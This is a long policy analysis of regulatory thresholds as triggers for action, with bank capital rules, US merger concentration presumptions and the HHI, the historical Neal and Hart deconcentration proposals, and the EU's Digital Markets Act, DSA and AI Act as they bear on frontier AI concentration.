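Once crossing a threshold has consequences, people change their behaviour to avoid it. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down when people start using it for control. A company's share of computing power may be a fair guide to its influence until someone regulates that share. If a rule counts the chips a company owns, the company can sell them to a friendly firm and rent them back. Similarly, if radiologists are tested on whether they can still read scans unaided, their hospital can coach them for the test and let them forget afterwards.

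Some changes in behaviour are desirable. Banks that held extra capital to avoid the thresholds, for example, were doing what Congress wanted. A drafter should ask whether the easiest way to improve the indicator also reduces the danger. For bank capital it often does, although a bank can also make its capital look higher by being slow to admit that loans have gone bad.

The incentive to stay below a threshold is strongest just beneath it. If a company faces a costly inquiry at 20 percent and nothing at 19.9, it will go to some trouble to stay at 19.9. Several companies may cluster there, and the monitor won't be able to tell which would otherwise have grown to 30 percent. These cliff effects can also discourage useful behaviour. One banking group complained to GAO that prompt corrective action stops banks from drawing on their capital in a downturn, when they most need it.

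A rule can reduce the problem by averaging the indicator over several years, measuring it on unannounced dates or increasing the response in small steps. It can also let the certifier consider evidence beyond the indicator. The 1991 law allows regulators to move a bank into a lower category if they find its practices unsafe, whatever its capital. But when GAO checked in 2007, only one of the four federal regulators had ever used this power, so a drafter should not rely heavily on such a power.

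### Indicators that anticipate the response

Some indicators become less informative even if nobody games them, because they already include a forecast of the response. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, give the example of a company's board that watches its share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. If investors expect the board to remove a bad chief executive, the price rises beforehand. A middling price may then mean either that the chief executive is bad and about to be removed, or that the chief executive is good enough to stay.

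Suppose the board wants to replace the chief executive whenever the company would be worth less than 50 under the present one, and that a replacement would add 20. A company worth 40 under its present chief executive would trade at 60, because investors expect the change. A company worth 60 under a chief executive who will stay would also trade at 60. If the board sees a price of 60, it cannot tell from the price alone whether to replace the chief executive.

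It can do so only with information of its own. The two possibilities are 20 apart, so in the model an independent estimate that is never wrong by more than 10 can separate them. If the maximum error is only slightly below 10, the market may still settle into a pattern in which the board intervenes too often. If the error can exceed 10, the model has no consistent price.

Bond and colleagues also find that the problem remains when a board commits in advance to a rule based on the price. Publishing the board's own estimate helps, as does watching the prices of the company's shares and debt together, but only if the estimate is already fairly good. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, add that when a government acts on prices, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know, so the price contains less information.

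Share prices, prediction markets and expert forecasts can reflect the response people expect, a problem that does not directly affect a count of chips. For example, a low forecast risk that a country's elections will stop being competitive could mean that its democracy is healthy, or that forecasters expect neighbouring states to step in. In the second case, if the neighbours relax because the forecast is low, they remove the reason it was low. A monitor could instead ask forecasters what would happen without any response, but nobody could check those answers if the response went ahead.

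### Single, composite and graduated thresholds

A threshold on one indicator is easy for the public to follow, but it misses any danger that shows up only in other indicators. A composite indicator combines several measures into one number. The model in GAO's 2011 report combined capital with earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets, unstable funding and an index of how concentrated a bank's lending was. As of early 2008, it estimated an average chance of failure within a year of about 20 percent for the banks that later failed without setting off the capital triggers, and 3 percent for healthy banks. By the error-cost rule, a 20 percent risk would justify a close inspection of a bank but probably not shutting it down.

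Combining measures can also hide a warning. American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six aspects of its condition, and also give it an overall rating that is not a simple average. Of 292 failed banks, 76 percent had received a 3 on at least one aspect before they failed. Yet for 65 percent the overall rating skipped 3, for example by falling from 2 to 4 in a single quarter.

A rule could instead require a response when any one of several indicators crosses its threshold. This catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. With three indicators like the one described earlier, and unrelated errors, the rule would catch 99 percent of dangerous companies but also flag 27 percent of harmless ones. Only about 16 percent of flagged companies would then be dangerous, which is above the 10 percent cutoff for an inquiry but far too low for a break-up.

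Graduated thresholds attach stronger responses to higher levels of an indicator, as the error-cost rule recommends. In a simple example from medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cutoffs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cutoff, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one. In a trigger for AI, an inquiry could take the place of the test.

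The 1991 GAO report proposed a four-phase "tripwire" system for banks. Regulators would act first on weak internal controls, then on problems with loans, earnings or management that had not yet reduced capital, then when capital fell below the minimum, and finally when it ran out. Regulators objected that they could not put numbers on things like the quality of management, and that they needed discretion. GAO answered that they could still waive a step if they justified and documented the decision. The law that followed attached firm consequences only to low capital, which left out the first two phases, the ones with the most lead time.

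Stepped thresholds do not help if an indicator jumps over them, so each one needs its own lead-time calculation. Take the company whose share rises by 12 points a year towards a limit of 60 percent, and suppose the three-year response is a two-year inquiry followed by a one-year break-up. The inquiry must still begin at 24 percent, but the authority can wait until the share reaches 48 percent to decide on the break-up, when it will have the inquiry's results.

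## Concentration thresholds in antitrust law

Competition authorities have used thresholds against concentrated economic power for decades. In the United States, a court presumes that a merger is illegal if it would give one company a large share of a market and make that market much more concentrated. Lawyers call this the structural presumption, because it depends on the structure of the market rather than on how the companies behave. The companies can rebut the presumption and still merge if they show that competition would not suffer.

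### How the presumption works

The presumption comes from *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). Philadelphia's second- and third-largest commercial banks wanted to merge, and the Justice Department sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Proving such a case directly requires predicting how the merged company would behave. The Supreme Court let the government rely on the presumption instead, and courts still follow that approach.

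A court first defines the market. The banks said they competed with lenders across the north-eastern United States, where their shares were small, and the trial court agreed. The Supreme Court instead chose the four counties around Philadelphia, because most customers could not practically bank elsewhere.

The court then calculates market shares and compares them with a threshold. In the four counties, the merged bank would have held at least 30 percent of commercial banking, and the two largest banks' combined share would have risen from 44 to 59 percent. The justices did not specify the smallest share they would consider a threat, but they were "clear that 30% presents that threat".

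Once a merger crosses the concentration threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the companies. In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), the banks argued that merging would let them compete with New York banks for large loans and would help Philadelphia's economy. The Supreme Court ruled that benefits in one market could not excuse harm in another, and blocked the merger. An AI company that dominates its home market might similarly argue that it needs its size to compete with foreign rivals, so anyone drafting a trigger should decide in advance whether to accept that argument.

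Later courts made rebuttal easier. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because one of them had already committed most of its reserves to long-term contracts, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete. In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), an appeals court ruled that companies need only produce enough evidence to cast doubt on the presumption, rather than "clearly" disprove the harm. The evidence must be stronger when concentration is higher. Once the companies produce it, the government must prove its case.

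### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration using every company's share rather than just one company's. It is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred companies with 1 percent each scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market of four companies with 25 percent each scores 2,500, while a market with one company at 70 percent and three at 10 percent each scores 5,200.

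Suppose six companies each hold a sixth of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 6 × 16.67², or about 1,667. If two of them merge, it becomes 33.33² + 4 × 16.67², or about 2,222. The increase is twice the product of the merging companies' shares, about 556 here, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

The Justice Department adopted the index in its 1982 merger guidelines, which told companies what mergers it was likely to challenge. It now issues guidelines jointly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the thresholds have moved up and back down:

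| Guidelines | HHI after the merger | Increase in HHI | Additional rule based on share | Two of six equal companies merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | 100 or more | A leading company with at least 35%, about twice the size of the next, buys one with at least 1% | Challenge likely |
| 1992 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | None | Presumed harmful |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 | None | No presumption |
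| 2023 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | Merged share above 30%, with an increase of more than 100 | Presumed harmful |

The 1982 guidelines also warned of a probable challenge to some mergers in markets with an index between 1,000 and 1,800. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) explains that the 2010 thresholds applied when five equal companies became four, and the 2023 thresholds apply when seven become six. The 2023 guidelines also dropped two safe harbours, under which the agencies would ordinarily leave a merger alone if it raised the index by less than 100 or left it below 1,500.

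The agencies changed the treatment of the six-company merger twice without a vote in Congress, because the Clayton Act's test stayed the same. An enforcer can easily update a threshold it writes for itself, which also makes the threshold a weak precommitment. The main restraint is the enforcer's reputation. In February 2025 the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the guidelines written under the previous administration, arguing that "constant turnover undermines agency credibility". The guidelines were still shaping the agencies' reviews in July 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

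### How courts have used the 2023 thresholds

The guidelines do not bind courts, though judges often find them persuasive. *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), by the competition lawyers Quillian and Nabili, reviews the written opinions up to October 2025. Judges cited the new guidelines mostly for points that the old ones also contained. Every government case in which judges cited them involved a merger that would also have crossed the 2010 thresholds. For example, when Tapestry, which owns Coach, tried to buy the owner of Michael Kors, the FTC's economist estimated that the merger would raise the index by 1,499, to 3,646. No court had yet had to rule on a merger that crossed the new thresholds but not the 2010 ones.

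The largest test since then is the merger of the American broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna. A federal court in California found that their combined market share would exceed 30 percent in all 31 local markets where both had stations, and 50 percent in 16 of them. The index would rise by 413 to 3,433 points, reaching between 3,361 and 7,422, according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar Tegna Merger Integration*. The court applied the 30 percent presumption from the 2023 guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but the index figures are also well above the 2010 thresholds.

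A group of states and DirecTV, a pay-TV company that carries local stations, brought the Nexstar case after the Justice Department ended its review early without formally demanding any changes. They won a preliminary injunction, which stops Nexstar and TEGNA from combining their operations until the case is over. An appeals court heard Nexstar's challenge to the injunction on 17 November 2026 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is due in July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*.

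A trigger for AI could borrow two features of this case. The first is having more than one possible enforcer. States and private parties can rely on the presumption in court even if the federal government does not want to. This matters more now that, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. The second is the injunction, which keeps the companies separate while the court decides and so preserves lead time.

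States have also tried to extend the presumption below 30 percent. They argued that Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery would together control about 27 percent or more of important markets in film distribution and cable television, according to The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026). The 1963 decision did not set a minimum share, which left room for this argument. Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot* reported that the states settled, so the question is still open. The Supreme Court has not decided a merger case on the merits since 1975, and lawyers disagree about whether today's justices would keep the presumption.

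### Disputes over the market

The thresholds are exact numbers, but the shares measured against them depend on how the market is defined. The usual test is to suppose that a single company controls every product in a proposed market. If it could profitably raise prices by a small but significant amount, often 5 percent, the market is broad enough. If too many customers would switch to an alternative, the market must include that alternative too.

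Suppose two glue makers together sell 35 percent of the tubes sold in shops and 5 percent of those sold through wholesalers. If they merged, their share would be 35 percent if shops are a separate market, but only 20 percent if the market includes both channels and each channel sells the same number of tubes. A similar question arose when Henkel, the maker of Loctite, tried to buy Liquid Nails for $725 million. Law360's *FTC's View Of Construction Adhesives Market Won The Day* reports that a court agreed with the FTC that the relevant market was the retail market for construction adhesives.

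The FTC was less successful against Meta, which had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. The judge thought they belonged in it, and ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved a monopoly. The FTC had to show that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, not when it bought the two companies, and TikTok had changed how people used social media before the trial. The FTC has appealed.

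AI products may change even more between an alarm and a trial. A drafter could write the market definition into the trigger, which would leave less to argue about, but the definition may soon be out of date. Alternatively, the certifier could define the market each time, but then the companies could delay a response by disputing each new definition.

### What the monitor is allowed to know

The authorities can apply a threshold only to mergers they know about. Since 1976, American law has required companies to notify the authorities of large mergers in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days. This is a self-executing trigger, since nobody has to order the wait. The notification requirement depends on size, not market share. In 2026 the deal generally has to exceed $133.9 million, and for smaller deals above that line the size of the companies also matters.

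A revised notification form that required much more information took effect in February 2025. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later because the FTC had exceeded its statutory authority, as Chambers recounts. An appeals court refused to keep the form in force during the appeal, so companies have used the older, shorter one since 19 March 2026. Later that month the agencies asked for public comments on improving the form, in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026).

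The ruling did not change the merger thresholds, but it reduced the information that authorities receive at the start of a review. A legislature that wanted a trigger based on computing power would do better to write the monitor's right to the data into the statute than to rely on reporting rules the monitor writes itself.

### Does the evidence support the thresholds?

The most direct evidence comes from mergers that went ahead. The economist John Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) collects published studies of such mergers in the United States. A typical study compares changes in the merging companies' prices with changes in prices that the merger should not have affected, such as those in another city. Prices rose after most of the mergers, and the average change was an increase of about 7 percent. In a 2017 article on the structural presumption, Kwoka found that prices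 rose after nearly all mergers that left six or fewer significant competitors.

Taken at face value, that would support a stricter threshold than the one in the 2010 guidelines. But Michael Vita and David Osinski, two FTC economists, objected in 2018 that the sample was small, came from a handful of industries and mixed precise estimates with imprecise ones. Researchers may also prefer to study mergers that look suspicious, which would exaggerate the harm. On the other hand, the authorities had already blocked some of the worst mergers, so the sample could not include them.

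*Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston, 2022) finds that the increase in the index is a good guide to whether a merger will harm consumers by raising prices, and that the level of the index adds nothing. The explanation comes from a standard model in which each company chooses how much to produce. In this model, a company's profit margin as a percentage of the price equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to price.

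Suppose two companies each have 10 percent of the market, the price is 100 and the elasticity is 1.5. Each has a margin of 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7, so its unit cost is 93.3. The merged company will leave the price at 100 only if its margin at that price equals the two old margins combined, about 13.3. Its unit cost must therefore fall to 86.7, a saving of about 7 percent. The required saving is the same no matter who holds the other 80 percent of the market.

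That merger raises the index by 200, the increase specified in the 2010 threshold. For two equal companies whose merger raises it by 100, the necessary saving is about 5 percent. Few mergers can count on savings of that size, and Nocke and Whinston conclude that the thresholds of the time may have let through many harmful mergers. Their result covers only what the merged company does on its own, so the level of the index may still matter if companies in a market with few competitors can coordinate their prices more easily.

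Critics of the thresholds can cite the same research, which suggests that half of the official test has little basis. They also point out that the index rose by roughly 600 in the Philadelphia case, six times the increase that now triggers the presumption. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* calls the market-share approach "anachronistic" and complains that it abandons the consumer welfare standard. Others object that the presumption places a heavy burden on companies when the evidence of harm is weak.

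Defenders reply that proving the effects of each merger would be slow and expensive, and that companies benefit from knowing where the threshold is. A clear threshold also deters companies from proposing harmful mergers. Quillian and Nabili raise this deterrence as a concern, because some of the abandoned mergers would have been useful. Neither side can measure the effect well, because nobody can observe the prices that would have followed a merger that never happened.

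The case for the presumption is strong at high concentration but weak near the threshold, where it depends mainly on saving time and reducing the proof needed. That is a reasonable basis for shifting the burden of proof, since a company can still meet it, but a poor one for an automatic break-up. The evidence also concerns prices, and a company could gain a dangerous amount of political power while its prices fell.

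### Growth without a merger

The presumption applies only when companies merge. If one of the six equal companies instead doubles its share to 33.3 percent by winning customers equally from the other five, the index rises from 1,667 to 2,000 and that company becomes as large as the merged company was. If it grows to 60 percent in the same way, the index reaches 3,920. The presumption applies in neither case.

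American law does prohibit monopolisation. But the government must prove both that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by improper means, rather than through a better product or good luck. In a famous 1945 decision against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was certainly not enough. A company can therefore pass the merger threshold and keep growing for a long time before its size matters in court. (The EU now places special duties on technology firms above a certain size, however they reached it.)

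Even some acquisitions fall below the threshold. If a company with 50 percent of the market buys one with 1 percent, the index rises by 2 × 50 × 1 = 100, but the threshold in the 2023 guidelines is a rise of "more than 100". Buying a start-up with no sales doesn't raise the index at all, however promising the start-up's technology. Instagram, for example, had no revenue when Facebook (now Meta) bought it.

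The 2023 guidelines are meant to cover some of these cases. Under them, a merger may be illegal if it entrenches a dominant position, for instance by removing a young company that might have become a threat. In the draft, the agencies suggested that a 30 percent share could show dominance, but they left this out of the final version, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The guidelines also cover mergers between a supplier and its customer, such as a chip maker and an AI developer. If a company's share of a product its rivals need is above 50 percent, the agencies will generally infer that it has or is approaching monopoly power over that product. Courts may not accept this inference, since they refused to apply a structural presumption to such mergers in the AT&T and Microsoft–Activision cases.

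### The Neal and Hart proposals

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American reformers proposed thresholds for concentration itself. The first proposal came from a White House task force that reported to President Lyndon Johnson in July 1968 and was led by Phil Neal, the dean of the University of Chicago Law School. Many economists then believed that a few large companies could keep prices high without explicit agreement, a problem that was hard to address through ordinary antitrust cases.

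The task force drafted a Concentrated Industries Act, which would have covered industries with annual sales above $500 million where four or fewer companies had held at least 70 percent of the market for most of a decade. The government could have sued any of these companies with more than 15 percent of the market, without having to prove wrongdoing. The court would have ordered changes meant to reduce each company's share to 12 percent or less within about four years. A company could have resisted a change by showing that the change would cause a substantial loss of economies of scale, the savings from producing in large quantities.

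The six equal companies would have escaped this law, because any four of them hold 66.7 percent. Five equal companies would have been covered, and each would have had to shrink from 20 to 12 percent, so at least nine companies would have had to share the market. Using ten years of data avoided a response to a temporary rise in concentration, but it also greatly delayed the response to a lasting one. A company that came to dominate a new technology in three years could have been secure in its position long before the threshold applied.

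Robert Bork, a member of the task force, dissented. He argued that if an industry stays concentrated for years without collusion, its large companies are probably more efficient, and that breaking them up would raise costs. President Johnson had already decided not to run again and did not publish the report. The next president, Richard Nixon, appointed another task force under the economist George Stigler, which advised against breaking up concentrated industries on the evidence then available.

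Senator Philip Hart of Michigan went further with the Industrial Reorganization Act, introduced in 1972 and again in 1973. The bill would have presumed monopoly power in any of these situations:

- A company earned an average return on net worth of more than 15 percent after tax over five consecutive years out of the last seven.
- Two or more companies in a market had not competed substantially on price for three consecutive years out of the last five.
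- Four or fewer companies made at least half of a market's sales in any one of the last three years.

A company could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its power came only from valid patents, or that breaking it up would mean losing substantial economies. A new commission would have studied seven industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers, and drawn up plans to reorganise them. A special court would have heard the cases.

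Hart's thresholds would have applied far more often than Neal's. Eight equal companies would have met his third threshold, although their index is only 1,250. The profit threshold also wasn't adjusted for inflation. When prices rise by 11 percent a year, as they did in 1974, a 15 percent return is worth less than 4 percent after inflation, so a company could have crossed the threshold without becoming more powerful.

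The main economic objection came from Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1973 that companies with lower costs grow large and earn more, so high profits in concentrated industries may reflect efficiency rather than market power. If large companies were colluding to keep prices high, their small rivals should also profit. Demsetz found that in concentrated industries the large companies earned more but the small ones generally did not. This weakened the claim that a high market share was enough to justify a break-up, though it did not show that concentration was harmless.

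Hart's bill never came to a vote in the full Senate, and Hart died in 1976. The bill threatened the country's largest employers, including the car makers of his own state, at a time when economists were losing confidence in the theory behind it. Both proposals tied the most drastic response in antitrust law to an indicator whose meaning was in dispute.

The government meanwhile challenged concentration case by case. In January 1969 it sued IBM, which dominated the computer industry, for monopolisation. Thirteen years later William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, dropped the unfinished case as without merit. Baxter, who had served on Neal's task force, issued the 1982 merger guidelines a few months later.

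## Thresholds for frontier concentration and lost fallback capacity

The European Union has done part of what Neal and Hart proposed. It imposes duties based on size itself, but these stop well short of an automatic break-up. Separate EU rules cover banks' dependence on technology suppliers, and oil-importing countries have shared a rule on emergency stocks since the 1970s.

### The Digital Markets Act

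The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, regulates companies it calls "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position or foreseeably soon will. The law lists the kinds of service that count, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

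These conditions are hard to prove, so the law presumes them from numbers:

- **Impact:** the company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- **Gateway:** the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
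- **Durability:** it met both user thresholds in each of the last three years.

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, after which the company has six months to comply. If the company does not report its numbers, the Commission can use whatever information it has.

The size threshold reflected the companies politicians had in mind rather than an estimate of harm. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said it roughly corresponded to the top half of a leading European share index, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement*.

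A company can rebut the presumption, but only "exceptionally", with arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued in court that raising doubts should be enough. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed a stricter test, a "high degree of plausibility", and recommended dismissing the appeal (Schrepel 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). The opinion does not bind the court. Some rebuttals succeed. In February 2026 the Commission decided not to designate Apple Maps, partly because relatively few people in the EU use it (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*).

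The durability condition prevents false alarms about short-lived popularity, but it uses up a lot of lead time. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and 120.4 million in the next six. If the DMA counted the same users and 2025 was the first qualifying year, the presumption could not apply until early 2028. Notification, designation and the compliance period could then take another ten months.

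### How the DMA reached cloud computing and AI

The numerical thresholds also did not cover Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that their individual users are hard to count because most of their business comes from contracts with organisations. If a hospital rents computing power from Azure, the users might be its staff, its patients, or only the hospital itself.

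The law also lets the Commission investigate whether a company that misses the numerical thresholds still meets the underlying conditions. It opened investigations into both clouds in November 2025 and designated them on 8 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lead of nearly two decades and proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to switch. It adds that large investments in AI reinforce these advantages. The two companies must comply by June 2027, almost 19 months after the investigations began.

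The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, objected in *Clouded Judgment* that the Commission was confusing gatekeeping with size. That is a fair criticism of the first two reasons, but the third, the difficulty of switching, is close to what a reversibility indicator should measure.

AI assistants are the next candidates for regulation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026), the European Commission concluded that the DMA needed no amendment, but promised to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. By June, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet were giving the Commission user numbers, as Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*. Having enough users is not sufficient for designation, because an AI service must also fit one of the categories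 listed in the law. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, through them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a train would seem to fit, while one that only answers questions might not.

A sister law, the Digital Services Act, imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines that 10 percent of the EU population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law on 31 August 2026, when its search function had 159.1 million EU users. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, pay for independent audits and give outsiders access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The law has no three-year condition, so the Commission could apply it sooner. This earlier trigger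 is easier to justify because the duties are milder than a break-up or a ban.

### The AI Act's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses the amount of computation in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

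As under the DMA, the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as test performance and number of users.

A developer can estimate training computation before the model exists, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Training computation has doubled about every six months, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on supply-chain chokepoints. At that pace, a threshold equal to the world's largest training run would be a quarter of the largest run a year later and a sixty-fourth after three years. GPT-4 was probably the only model above 10^25 floating-point operations when it came out in March 2023. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025.

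The threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model was a strong competitor to the leading models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek's report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold.

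The Commission can amend the number, but someone has to remember to do so. A rule on frontier concentration could instead use a relative threshold, such as counting as "frontier" any developer whose largest training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest in the world. The definition would update automatically, provided that developers had to disclose the size of their runs. If only two companies still met it after a few years, that would be a warning sign.

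### A worked example of frontier concentration

Suppose four companies supply all frontier AI, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, above the American threshold of 1,800.

Now suppose the certifier decides that the market also includes 40 small suppliers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that each supplier has a 1 percent share. The four companies' shares shrink to 24, 18, 12 and 6 percent, which contribute 1,080 to the index. The small suppliers add 40, so the index is 1,120. The index falls below 1,800 once the open-weight suppliers' combined share passes about 23 percent.

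The certifier must also decide which companies count as suppliers. If the forty small companies all run one developer's model, they may set prices independently but still depend on the same technology. Counting that developer as holding the whole 40 percent raises the index to 2,680.

Actual data are just as sensitive to definitions. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025, and the other rows come from *Artificial Intelligence*.

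| What is measured | HHI | Main weakness as an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, among the five leading developers | About 2,200 | Leaves out everyone else |
| Computing power, as a share of the world's supply | About 280 to 630, if all other users are small | Includes chips that do no frontier work |
| Cloud revenue | 1,410 | Covers much besides AI |
| Use of models on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | About 1,150 | One platform, whose customers can easily switch |
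| Number of frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | About 490 | Counts a minor model the same as the best one |
| Number of frontier models released, by country, 2026 | About 5,500 | Only 23 models, from part of a year |

The first two rows describe the same developers and the same chips. OpenAI's 28 percent of the five developers' computing power is 10 to 15 percent of the world's, so the five together use roughly 36 to 54 percent of the world's computing power. Measuring shares against the world total instead of the five developers' total multiplies the index by the square of that fraction.

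Of the four common measures of concentration, computing power is the best early sign, because a company needs chips before it can train a model or serve customers. Revenue is easier to audit, but a company that uses low prices to gain dominance may have little revenue. User numbers are closer to a measure of dependence, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts the same as a ministry that cannot work without one. Capability makes a frontier company dangerous, but a single release can change the ranking of the best models. The last rows of the table are a weak substitute for capability because they count models rather than measure how good they are.

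None of these measures shows how hard it would be to switch providers. Concentration in cloud revenue is below the American threshold, yet the Commission found that customers of the two largest clouds struggle to switch. Supply further up the chain is much more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the index at 4,174 for the fast memory used in AI chips, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and about 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A trigger that covered only AI developers would miss these problems. But many of the suppliers are abroad, where the authority that spots a problem may have no power to respond.

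### Matching the response to the evidence

A drafter can use expert disagreement about the market to choose the response. The rule below calculates the index twice, once for the leading developers alone and once for all suppliers that customers could plausibly use. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Condition | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of computing power, users and large training runs | Narrow index above 1,800 | Paperwork and some lost secrecy |
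| Merger standstill, even for start-ups with no revenue | Narrow index above 2,500 | Delayed or abandoned deals |
| Access duties, such as letting customers move their data and rivals connect | Narrow index above 2,500, and evidence that customers cannot switch | Engineering work and possible security problems |
| Break-up | Both indexes above 2,500, and repeated breaches of the access duties | Lost efficiency, hard to undo |

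In the four-company example, with indexes of 3,000 and 1,100, the companies would have to disclose and could not complete an acquisition without clearance. Access duties would depend on evidence about switching, and a break-up would be ruled out. The five actual developers, with an index of about 2,200, would only have to disclose.

The DMA also escalates in steps. A designated gatekeeper must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector and meet the access duties. If the Commission finds at least three breaches within eight years, it can, after a further investigation, temporarily ban certain acquisitions or order structural changes, including a sale of part of the business. Whether a company can be broken up therefore depends on how it behaves after designation, which is easier to prove than the significance of its market share.

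Access duties have begun to affect AI. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants, by June 2027, the same access to Android that its own Gemini has, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026). Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Commission used ordinary competition law to make Meta keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots during an investigation. An interim order like this preserves lead time, as the injunction in the Nexstar case did.

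Compliance has been mixed. By April 2026 the European Commission had opened seven proceedings for breaches of the DMA. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were unfinished. The Commission acknowledged that some gatekeepers had chosen approaches that may delay or limit the law's effect. A threshold can also influence companies before they cross it. British regulators never opened the investigations that many expected into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but *Digital Markets Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, credits the threat of designation with getting both companies to lower their fees for moving data out.

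### Measuring whether a supplier can be replaced

Lower fees make it easier to leave a supplier only if there is another one to switch to. Kirkwood notes that a worldwide Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Even customers who were legally free to switch had to wait.

The EU's most detailed rules on this problem apply to finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial companies must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support a critical function, they grade the supplier on a scale from easily substitutable to not substitutable. If they choose one of the worst grades, they must say whether this is because there are no real alternatives, because the service is difficult to move, or both. They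 also record whether they have an exit plan, how hard it would be to bring the service back in-house and what would happen if it stopped.

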